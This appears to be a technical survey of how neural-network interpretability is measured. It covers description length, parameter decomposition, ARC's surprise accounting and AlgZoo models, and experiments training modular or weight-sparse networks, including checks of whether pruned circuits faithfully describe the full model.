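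A classical theorem shows that changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters the length of the shortest description by no more than the length of a translator between them. The translator is short compared with a very long description, but it may be much longer than the description of a twelve-node circuit. The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. "It uses a Fourier transform" is a short explanation of the modular addition network for a mathematician, but someone else would need a lesson first. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability.

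In an early application of description length to interpretability, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed in 2024 treating sparse autoencoders as compression. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) summarises this view as treating a sparse autoencoder as a lossy compressor of a model's activations. Counting bits can reverse a comparison based on sparsity. Suppose one autoencoder uses 20 active features from a dictionary of 1,024, and another uses 15 from a dictionary of 65,536. The second is sparser, but identifying its active features takes 15 × 16 = 240 bits, against 20 × 10 = 200 for the first. This matters because larger dictionaries tend to split features into ever finer ones, and a count of active features alone does not limit the splitting.

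### Splitting a network's weights into parts

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations, but Braun and colleagues wanted a short description of the network's weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components. These must add up to the original weights, the network should need few of them for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

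They measure simplicity by *rank*. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction in its output, and a matrix of rank *r* is a sum of *r* such pieces. The method works as follows:

1. Write all the network's weights as one long list, θ. Create C components P₁ to P_C, each a list of the same length, and train their sum to match θ. The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between θ and ΣP_c.
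2. For each input x, estimate how much each component affects the output, using the slope of the output with respect to the weights.
3. Keep the *k* components with the largest estimated effects and add them together to make a stripped-down network, κ(x). The minimality loss is the difference between its output and the original network's output on the same input.
4. Compute a simplicity loss for the components that were kept, Σ|λ|^p, with *p* between 0 and 1. Each λ is the strength of one rank-one piece. Rank itself moves in whole steps, which gives the training procedure no slope to follow, so this sum stands in for it.
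5. Adjust the components to reduce the total, and repeat with more inputs:

loss = faithfulness + β × minimality + α × simplicity.

In practice, Braun and colleagues chose the largest effects across a batch of inputs, so that some inputs could use more components than others.

The losses approximate a count of bits. For one input, the ideal count is

bits(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank of P_c),

where the sum covers only the active components. The first term names a component, and α is the number of bits that record how strongly each rank-one piece matters.

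With C = 1,024 and α = 8, an input that needs two separate rank-one components takes 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits to describe. Merging them into one rank-two component reduces this to 10 + 16 = 26 bits. But an input that needs only one of them takes 18 bits if they are separate and 26 if they are merged. Merging therefore saves bits overall only if the two are active together often enough. Raising α makes merging less favorable, and at α = 0 everything merges into a single component, the original network. The number of "mechanisms" in a network thus depends partly on the researcher's choice of α.

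The formula also omits the length of a description of what each component does. A reader would need that description to understand the component's name.

A decomposition can sum to the original weights and use few components per input without revealing anything about the network. For example, Braun and colleagues describe training a separate expert network for each task, then adding to every expert an equal share of the difference between the original weights and the sum of the experts. The adjusted experts sum exactly to the original, and each task needs only one of them, but they need not resemble anything the original network does. To exclude such cases, they want inactive components to be removable partly or wholly, in any combination, without changing the output. Checking every combination is infeasible, so their method only approximates this condition.

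### Results on toy models and a language model

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One compressed 5 features into 2 hidden dimensions, and a larger version 40 into 10. In both, the components pointed almost exactly in the directions of the correct weights, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match, but they were about 11% and 7% too small. Another toy model used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second one. This error was more common when the neurons were spread over two layers.

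These results often took extensive tuning. With a handmade network that computed four functions, small changes in the settings caused large changes in the outcome, and Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example they show from many runs. The method also needs a good value of *k*, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Each component uses as much memory as the whole network.

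*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed the need to choose *k*. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts from the start, which saves memory. For every part, a small extra network predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between *g* and 1, so a part with *g* = 0 may be anywhere from fully off to fully on, while a part with *g* = 1 always stays on. A penalty lowers *g* wherever this random scaling leaves the output nearly unchanged. On the toy models with 5 and 40 features, the parts were within about 1% of the correct size.

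The new method also contradicted an earlier result. In the model with 50 neurons and 100 functions, the older method divided the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The newer method found 50 rank-one parts that were active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single mechanism. They attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen *k*. But their own method also split the matrix into roughly one part per function when they set the penalty on *g* too high. The number of mechanisms someone would have to learn to understand this matrix therefore depends on a setting, and could be 1 or about 100.

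Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random ablation can miss rare harmful combinations, so they also searched for the most damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant parts and trained the decomposition to withstand them. They also penalized frequently active parts, which made the method less likely to combine two unrelated functions in one part.

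The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position in the text. Just naming 205 parts out of 10,000 takes about 2,700 bits. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition was only moderately robust. As the search for harmful ablations went from 20 steps to 320, a measure of the difference between the two models' predictions rose from 0.83 to 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit noise in parts that hardly matter, but they expect much better results are possible.

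They also altered the model's predictions of emoticons by changing a single part by hand. Still, they call the length of their description "merely a proxy measure". They want a short account of the computation, including how the parts interact through the network's nonlinearities, and a short list of weights may not provide one.

Goodfire, the company where several of these researchers work, divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a model into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Parameter decomposition covers only the first step, but a reader's study time includes all three.

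### Adding the cost of interpretation

The framework that Gauderis and colleagues presented at an ICML 2026 workshop has a separate term for this missing work. They describe a model as a wiring diagram together with the calculation that each part performs. The description length of an explanation is then

L = L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpreting the parts).

The first two terms depend only on the model and the chosen code. The third measures how much description is needed to connect the parts to concepts the reader already has, so it varies between readers.

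Splitting a part of a model into smaller parts improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the model as it adds in interpreting it. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. Suppose a part takes 500 bits to describe, and we can replace it with five parts that take 60 bits each, plus 80 bits to describe how they connect. This saves 120 bits. But if the new parts are so unfamiliar that interpreting them takes 150 extra bits, the full explanation becomes 30 bits longer.

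The criterion specifies what a researcher would have to measure, but not how to measure the effort of interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues focus on shortening the model's description, which a computer can do, and argue that this will usually help the reader too.

### Compact proofs

Another approach measures how much an explanation shortens a proof. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then wrote different proofs of a minimum accuracy for the model. The Alignment Research Center, which supported the work, discussed the results in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

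The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. For example, a network that reads four numbers from 1 to 64 has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes one line and is useless. Other proofs fall between these two and use some knowledge of the network's structure. Better knowledge gives a shorter proof of the same bound, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length.

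According to Braun and colleagues, Gross and colleagues' main claim is that we can measure how well someone understands a network by how much that understanding shortens proofs about its behaviour. ARC thinks the experiment clearly demonstrates that shorter proofs better explain the network's accuracy, and compares this with mathematicians' sense that shorter proofs offer more insight.

ARC nevertheless thinks that proofs are unworkable for large networks in the long run. A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interfere with each other, including interactions that have nothing to do with how the network succeeds. Each possible interaction adds a worst-case error, so the bounds become looser as the proofs become shorter. A researcher who understood a network well might still be unable to prove much about it.

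### Surprise accounting

ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which assumes that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. We might estimate in this way that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because we know of no pattern that would favour any digit. The estimate is open to revision if someone finds a pattern. ARC scores such explanations with *surprise accounting*:

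total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the conditions that had to be met for the explanation to hold. The second measures how unlikely the result remains given the explanation. Both are in bits, and their sum resembles the two-part total in minimum description length.

ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs TRUE. The inputs can be set in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads.

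| What the reader has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern across the two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the circuit ends in one reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits. The full pattern is that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

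ARC applied the same accounting to a trained network with two hidden neurons and 10 weights. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and scores each position. Its task is to pick the position of the second-largest number, which here is the smaller of the two. It is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts.

The hidden neurons use ReLU, which divides the possible inputs into regions. ARC's *AlgZoo* shows that in each region the score for x₁ minus the score for x₀ is

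Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ between regions. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₀ is larger and negative whenever x₁ is larger. The explanation has four steps:

1. Rescale the hidden neurons so that both input weights have size 1. This works whatever the weights are, so it adds no surprise.
2. Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size. These 14 yes-or-no facts add 14 bits and determine how the regions are arranged.
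3. In four of the six regions, check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. This adds 4 bits and is enough to show that Δ has the right sign there.
4. In the other two regions, which contain the line where x₀ = x₁, check that a₀ and a₁ are almost equal. They agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, a coincidence worth 11 bits in each region, or about 22 in all.

The total is 14 + 4 + 22, or about 40 bits. The explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so hardly any surprise remains. ARC also used it to write a version of the network by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, that never makes a mistake.

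By ARC's definition, someone fully understands a model when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. ARC judges, but has not measured, that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients in step 4 nearly equal. The only firm upper limit on the optimisation is the number of bits in the weights, which is 320 if each weight takes 32 bits.

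Checking regions one by one would not count as understanding in a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the surprise of the explanation would soon exceed the size of the network's weights.

### AlgZoo

The 10-weight network belongs to AlgZoo, a collection of models that ARC released in January 2026. The models perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC hoped researchers would try to understand slightly complex models fully rather than very complex ones in part.

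The largest model that ARC says it "more-or-less" understands has 32 parameters. The model finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately. What ARC learned helped it build a version that is 99.99% accurate.

The next model ARC put substantial effort into has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. They track the largest number so far, or what the largest would be if one position were left out. ARC then used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections, and ARC could not match them with those in its handmade network.

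ARC therefore set the more limited challenge of estimating the model's accuracy from its structure at least as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation. For most of AlgZoo's larger models, ARC would consider this a major research breakthrough.

Two readers published partial analyses in reply. One approximated four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the model's accuracy, and described the hidden state as moving along a spiral whose angle encodes a position. This second reader said an early version of the explanation was long and needed a more compact form. When ARC asked for an accuracy estimate, the same reader worked out which neurons are active at each step, which turns the network into a series of simpler linear calculations.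 Neither reader reported an estimate that could be compared with random testing.

### Does a short description make a model quick to understand?

A model can have a short description and still be hard to understand. The weights of one 432-parameter model take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits per weight, about as much as 1,700 characters of plain text. They specify the model's behaviour exactly, yet specialists who had all of them could not fully explain it.

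One answer is that the shortest description is not the list of weights and would be easier to understand, but the reader would still have to find it. No general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so any length researchers report is only an upper limit on the shortest length. A search can also fail if someone keeps only the observations that clearly shorten the explanation. In ARC's circuit of logic gates, noticing the pattern of NOT gates reduced the total by only 0.08 bits, so someone searching this way would probably have discarded that observation, although the final explanation depends on it.

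A short description can also be hard to use once someone has found it. A compressed file holds the same text in fewer bits, but nobody can read it without expanding it first. The Collatz rule takes one line to state: halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, passing through numbers as high as 9,232, and there is no obvious way to predict this from the rule without working through the steps.

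Long descriptions can be easy to understand. If a circuit repeats one pattern a hundred times, an edge count makes it look complicated. Description length handles this case well, because a good code can include the pattern once and add "repeat 100 times". It works less well for a telephone directory, whose numbers follow no pattern. No code can shorten the directory much, but anyone can look up a number in seconds. ARC would accept a lookup table as the explanation of a network that had only memorised facts, if no other explanation had a lower total surprise. Whether a reader could understand such a network quickly depends on whether the test of understanding lets them use notes.

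Gauderis and colleagues concede that "a concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret". For example, a shorter description might replace simple linear parts with nonlinear ones that are harder to relate to familiar concepts. Their first reply is a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. A model that performs well has presumably found real regularities in its task, and people often have concepts for them. Compression removes what is redundant and should leave these regularities exposed. Their second reply is that, in practice, compressing models has often produced interpretable parts.

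Their other reply is that researchers can choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to find easier, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks models by how easy they are to interpret, shortening the description is guaranteed to improve the explanation as a whole. This holds even if explanatory optimism is false. If a model contains nothing that people would find simple, the attempt to compress it will fail, and researchers will learn something from the failure.

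The guarantee is valid, but it assumes the link between description length and ease of understanding that a label-free measure is supposed to establish. Whoever chooses the code must already know which structures people find easier, and a preference for sparsity is so far an educated guess. Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing capacity, which is a poor model of a person. They point to newer measures that assume a limited observer. Researchers could test the link by fitting a code to readers' study times on some models and checking whether it predicts the times for others.

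## Experiments that train networks to be modular or sparse

If modularity or sparsity makes a network easier to explain, training for either should help the people who study it. Several groups have tried this, and most judged the result by a second computed score, such as circuit size. None measured whether people took less time to understand the changed network than an ordinary one.

### Training for modularity

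Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, whose weights are random. When divided into twelve clusters, their untrained digit classifiers had normalised cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of a typical cluster's edge weight connected it to other clusters. Training lowered the cut in most cases, but a mid-sized classifier of colour photographs became more modular only if the researchers also pruned it.

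Clusters may form when parts of a network work on separate problems. One experiment tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one set, both digits were the same and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits could differ and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it had to read each half separately. The results gave the idea modest support. The networks trained on sums were more modular relative to their shuffled copies, but their cuts were no lower.

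Filan and colleagues also trained small digit classifiers with a penalty to lower the cut. The penalty applies to the eigenvalues that spectral clustering computes, which are small when a network divides easily into groups. The figures below are averages over ten networks.

| Training | Cut | Cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| With penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
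| With pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| With pruning and penalty | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

The penalty alone lowered the cut from 10.02 to 8.93. But shuffling the weights of those networks lowered it further, to 8.14, so the penalty had worked mainly by changing the mix of large and small weights rather than by arranging them into clusters. The penalty and pruning together produced networks that were more modular than their shuffled copies, but 3.8 percentage points less accurate than networks trained with pruning alone. Filan and colleagues hoped that modular networks would be easier to interpret, but they measured only the cut and did not test interpretability.

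Whether clusters help a reader depends largely on whether each one has its own function. Casper and colleagues' follow-up found that the clusters in image classifiers often do perform distinct subtasks. Less encouragingly, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) cites later experiments on toy networks whose built-in modules specialised only when they were almost completely separate.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to reach that kind of separation. They measure the clusterability of a weight matrix as

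C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

With *k* equal clusters and no structure, C is about 1/*k*. In the small example network discussed earlier, C is 1 for Version A and 1/2 for Version B, which is no better than chance for two clusters. Training then minimises

loss = prediction loss − λC,

where λ sets how much clusterability counts. The researchers did not search for good clusters. They divided each layer into four equal groups before training and let the loss push the weights to fit. Starting from better clusters gave no lasting advantage.

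Without this loss, an image classifier had a clusterability of only 0.6 with two clusters, against 0.5 by chance. Two rounds of fine-tuning with the loss raised the clusterability of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters. Golechha and colleagues also trained simple classifiers of digits and photographs and a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, and fine-tuned two larger language models, GPT-2 and Gemma.

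They report that modularity caused no overall loss of performance. The modular-addition model still solved its task completely with every component fully clustered. For GPT-2, they looked for the highest clusterability each layer could reach before performance suffered, so the lack of a loss there is partly a result of the procedure. The modular version of Gemma, which they trained on chemistry questions, did worse than the ordinary one.

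Golechha and colleagues used two tests of whether the networks had become easier to explain. In the first, they switched off every cluster but one to see whether that cluster was sufficient for a given kind of input, then switched off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. One cluster of the modular photograph classifier was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but the clusters of an ordinary classifier were at least as specialised as those of the modular one. In Gemma, the clusters hardly specialised in types of chemistry question, with or without the loss.

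The second test measured circuit size. For each class of photograph, an automatic procedure removed connections that did not contribute to the answer and counted the parameters that remained. The ordinary classifier's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the modular one's. By the researchers' count, the connections that the loss penalises make up less than 0.4% of the network, so removing them cannot account for the difference, and the loss seems to have reorganised the circuits.

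The circuits were smaller but the clusters were no more specialised, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that their modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". The modular-addition model, for example, appeared to use the same Fourier method as an ordinary network, so a reader might have fewer connections to search through but would still have to recognise a Fourier transform.

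### Weight-sparse transformers

The most detailed attempt to make a language model easier to explain is by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who found the string-closing circuit described earlier. They kept nearly all weights fixed at zero while training transformers on Python code. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes that a network with many more neurons, each with a few dozen connections instead of thousands, may be simpler to understand. With so few connections, the model has less room to spread one concept over many neurons.

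The training procedure repeats two steps:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

The model starts with all its weights, and the fraction it keeps shrinks during the first half of training until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A weight that falls to zero can return later if an update makes it large enough. Activations are also mildly sparse, with about a quarter nonzero at each node location.

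To measure how easy a model is to interpret, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. One is the string-closing task. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds items to the two in different ways. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

1. Give every node a switch, and freeze the nodes that are switched off at their average activation.
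2. Train the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on.
3. Adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. Count the edges between the remaining nodes.

The final score is the geometric mean of the 20 edge counts, which is the 20th root of their product. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 370. Halving the smallest circuit improves the score as much as halving the largest. This is convenient for comparing models by ratios, but halving the largest circuit would probably save far more time for a reader who had to study all the circuits.

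At the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting ordinary code), the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model, whose weights are nearly all nonzero. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but made it less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrank its circuits and made it more capable.

Sparse models trained with this method need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros do little to speed them up. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and they found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

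Researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with simple maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models at each layer. In the sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, changed its value, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Editing a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

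Gao and colleagues mainly use edge count as a proxy for how easy a circuit is to understand. They supported this proxy by explaining three circuits by hand, which took roughly a researcher-day each. The string-closing circuit uses 9 edges, and its four central components have 41 in the whole model. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without being told the task. The components of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 edges, and related parts left out of the explanation add 1,217 more. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. The small circuits are therefore easiest to read for someone who already knows which behaviour to look for. Gao and colleagues did not do comparable manual work on a dense model's circuits, so they cannot say how much longer it would have taken to explain a circuit 16 times larger.

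### Does the small circuit describe the model?

In 2026 another researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes rather than edges. This makes its agreement with the original result stronger evidence, because a model with few weights would have few edges in its circuits however many nodes they contained.

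The same researcher then showed that pruning can find circuits the full model does not use. In a nonsense version of the first task, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size distinguished the two tasks, but someone who saw only the 30-node circuit would conclude that the model had learned the nonsense rule.

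Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the model was ablated. In one circuit, a node had negative activations for female names, but in the full model it had positive activations for male names. In another, an attention head that normally attends to the name instead averaged evenly over the whole text. The circuit still worked because the remaining signals came almost entirely from names. Someone who studied only the circuit would miss the step in which the full model locates the name.

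The clearest failures came from prompts with two names. All the prompts used for pruning contained one male and one female name, so two rules fitted them: choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or choose the one that does not match the second. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model answered 81% of such prompts correctly, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, so a reader who understood one of them perfectly would still fail a test of predicting the full model's answers.

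One cause is the same rescaling step that accounts for part of self-repair. Pruning removes most of the contributions to the model's running total, so the rescaling amplifies those that remain, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the rescaling made the two-name circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it does not fully solve the problem.

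The replication may overstate the problem for Gao and colleagues' circuits. It set ablated nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values. The researcher who ran the replication later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the simplest pronoun task would have required around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had also checked that ablating their circuits ruined the model's performance. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to pass than ablation to the average.

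*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also tests what happens when only the circuit is removed, using 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the right word, but removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other parts of the model also supported the right word and that the circuit was a correct but incomplete account of how the model reached it.

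More generally, ablating everything outside a circuit at once can hide errors that cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three parts of a model contribute 4, 3 and −3 to an answer's score. Removing the last two leaves the total at 4, so a circuit containing only the first part looks perfect. The proposed remedy is to remove random subsets of the parts outside the circuit. Removing only the second part changes the total to 1, and removing only the third changes it to 7, so the circuit fails the test.

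A stronger version, which Bushnaq and colleagues use in their decomposition of a language model, searches for the most damaging subset to ablate. This search must be limited, or even a faithful circuit could fail. Suppose that 1,000 irrelevant parts each raise or lower the score by 0.01, depending on the input. An adversary that can choose separately for every input could remove about 500 parts with effects in the same direction and change the score by 5. One suggested rule is that the adversary must choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs. The small effects then mostly cancel, since 500 random contributions typically add up to only about 0.2. The replication left open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under this kind of test.

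### Pruning an ordinary network

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to get the same benefit by deleting weights from a trained model. Zhang tested this on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs. The measures of how easy the model was to understand were again computed scores, chiefly the number of nodes in the circuit for each class of photograph.

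To avoid misleading circuits, Zhang required them to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and did not let the rescaling step amplify the remaining nodes. Zhang also trimmed the circuits of different models until each matched its own model's decisions equally well. Pruned models usually need further training to recover their accuracy, so Zhang included a dense model with the same further training but no pruning in the comparison.

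Pruning made the weights much more modular. The gap between the network's cut and that of its shuffled copies rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 after pruning 70% of the weights, and to 1.03 after pruning 90%. The circuits grew slightly, from an average of 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model to between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned ones. Further training without pruning also enlarged the circuits slightly, but pruning added to the increase.

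Counting weights instead of nodes would have reversed the conclusion. The circuits had about 3 times fewer weights after 70% pruning and 9 times fewer after 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Their share of the remaining weights did not fall. Zhang prefers to count nodes because nodes are what a reader has to interpret. Fewer weights could still save some time if the reader also has to trace the connections between nodes, but the number of nodes to interpret did not change.

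The circuits seem to contain what the model needs. Pruning 70% of the weights without further training reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the correct class's log-probability. Restoring the same number of weights in other circuits or random places reversed at most 42%. These results make it less likely that the circuits failed to shrink just because the search had found the wrong nodes.

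Zhang's explanation is that a network trained to be sparse can organise its computation around the few connections it has, whereas pruning deletes connections from a computation that is already organised. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has trained the same architecture with sparse weights for comparison. It also does not rule out other ways of converting a finished model. According to Zhang, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weights of pretrained language models as products of sparse matrices, which creates new units instead of keeping the old ones as pruning does, and finds smaller circuits at matched fidelity.

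### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuit size depends on the choice of tasks and on the pruning method. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid both by asking whether a short rule can say when a single weight matters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
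2. Show these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. Each function answers yes or no for every position in the text.
3. Score the candidates and keep the best one.
4. Test that rule on new text from the same source.

The score has two parts. Let L be the model's average prediction loss. *Recovery* measures how much of the weight's effect returns when the weight works only where the rule says yes:

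recovery = 1 − (L(weight on where the rule says yes) − L(full model)) / (L(weight off) − L(full model)).

*Inverse* uses the same formula, but with the weight on only where the rule's answer is no. A good rule has high recovery and low inverse. Suppose the loss is 2.0000 for the full model and 2.0010 with the weight off. If the loss is 2.0001 with the weight on only where the rule's answer is yes, recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9. If the loss is 2.0009 with the weight on only where the answer is no, inverse is 0.1. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75.

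A rule that selects every position would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject rules that select more than half of all positions. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model has a much more informative rule, which is that it matters at the words "import" and "from". On the sample text, this rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. To pass in the last column, a weight needed an average score over ten new samples that was high enough and reliably better than that of an uninterpretable weight. The two story models come from the replication described above.

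| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they share an architecture and a training text. On the strictest test, the share of weights that could be explained was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. The Python model differs from Pythia in its training text as well as its sparsity, and rules about individual words may suit code better than general text. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

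This test comes closer than an edge count to measuring whether a reader could understand the model, because someone could use the rules to predict where a weight matters. But a language model wrote the rules, and no person tried to use them. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most depend on a single word or its immediate neighbours, so they cannot express a condition such as being inside an open string.

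Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no robust rule, and understanding a model takes more than rules for individual weights. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The procedure gave each weight its own rule, such as one for single-digit numbers and another for three-digit numbers. A reader would still have to work out what the neuron does with these inputs and where its output goes.

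### Optimising for a measure

A measure can stop tracking what it is meant to measure once someone optimises for it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. The optimisation changed the model itself in some of these experiments and only the description of it in others.

Training a model to score well on a measure of modularity or sparsity does change the model, but perhaps not in a way that helps a reader understand it. Filan and colleagues' penalty lowered the cut by changing the mix of weights. Golechha and colleagues pushed clusterability close to its maximum, but the clusters specialised no more than before. Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser can improve one score while worsening another. They replaced each node's activation with one of two values to test whether a reader could treat the node as simply on or off. Sparser models had smaller circuits, but this simplification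 generally worked less well for their nodes, although the results were noisy. In such a model, a reader has fewer connections to trace but more to explain about how strongly each node responds.

Optimising a circuit is riskier because the model stays the same. If a new pruning method halves the size of the circuits, the model itself is no easier to understand. The method may have found a better description of the model, or a circuit that gets the right answers through a different computation from the model's. The replication switched to zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, which shows how easily a researcher can unintentionally choose the second kind of circuit.

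Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's figures give some idea of how large the distortion can be, because their procedure optimises by picking the best of many candidate rules. On the text used to write the rules, 12.0% of Pythia's weights appeared interpretable. On new text the figure fell to 5.0%, and the stricter ten-sample test removed nearly all of those. For Gao and colleagues' sparse model, the figure fell only from 37.3% to 35.3% on new text. Selection inflated the dense model's figure much more, so a comparison based on the original text would have understated the difference between the two models.

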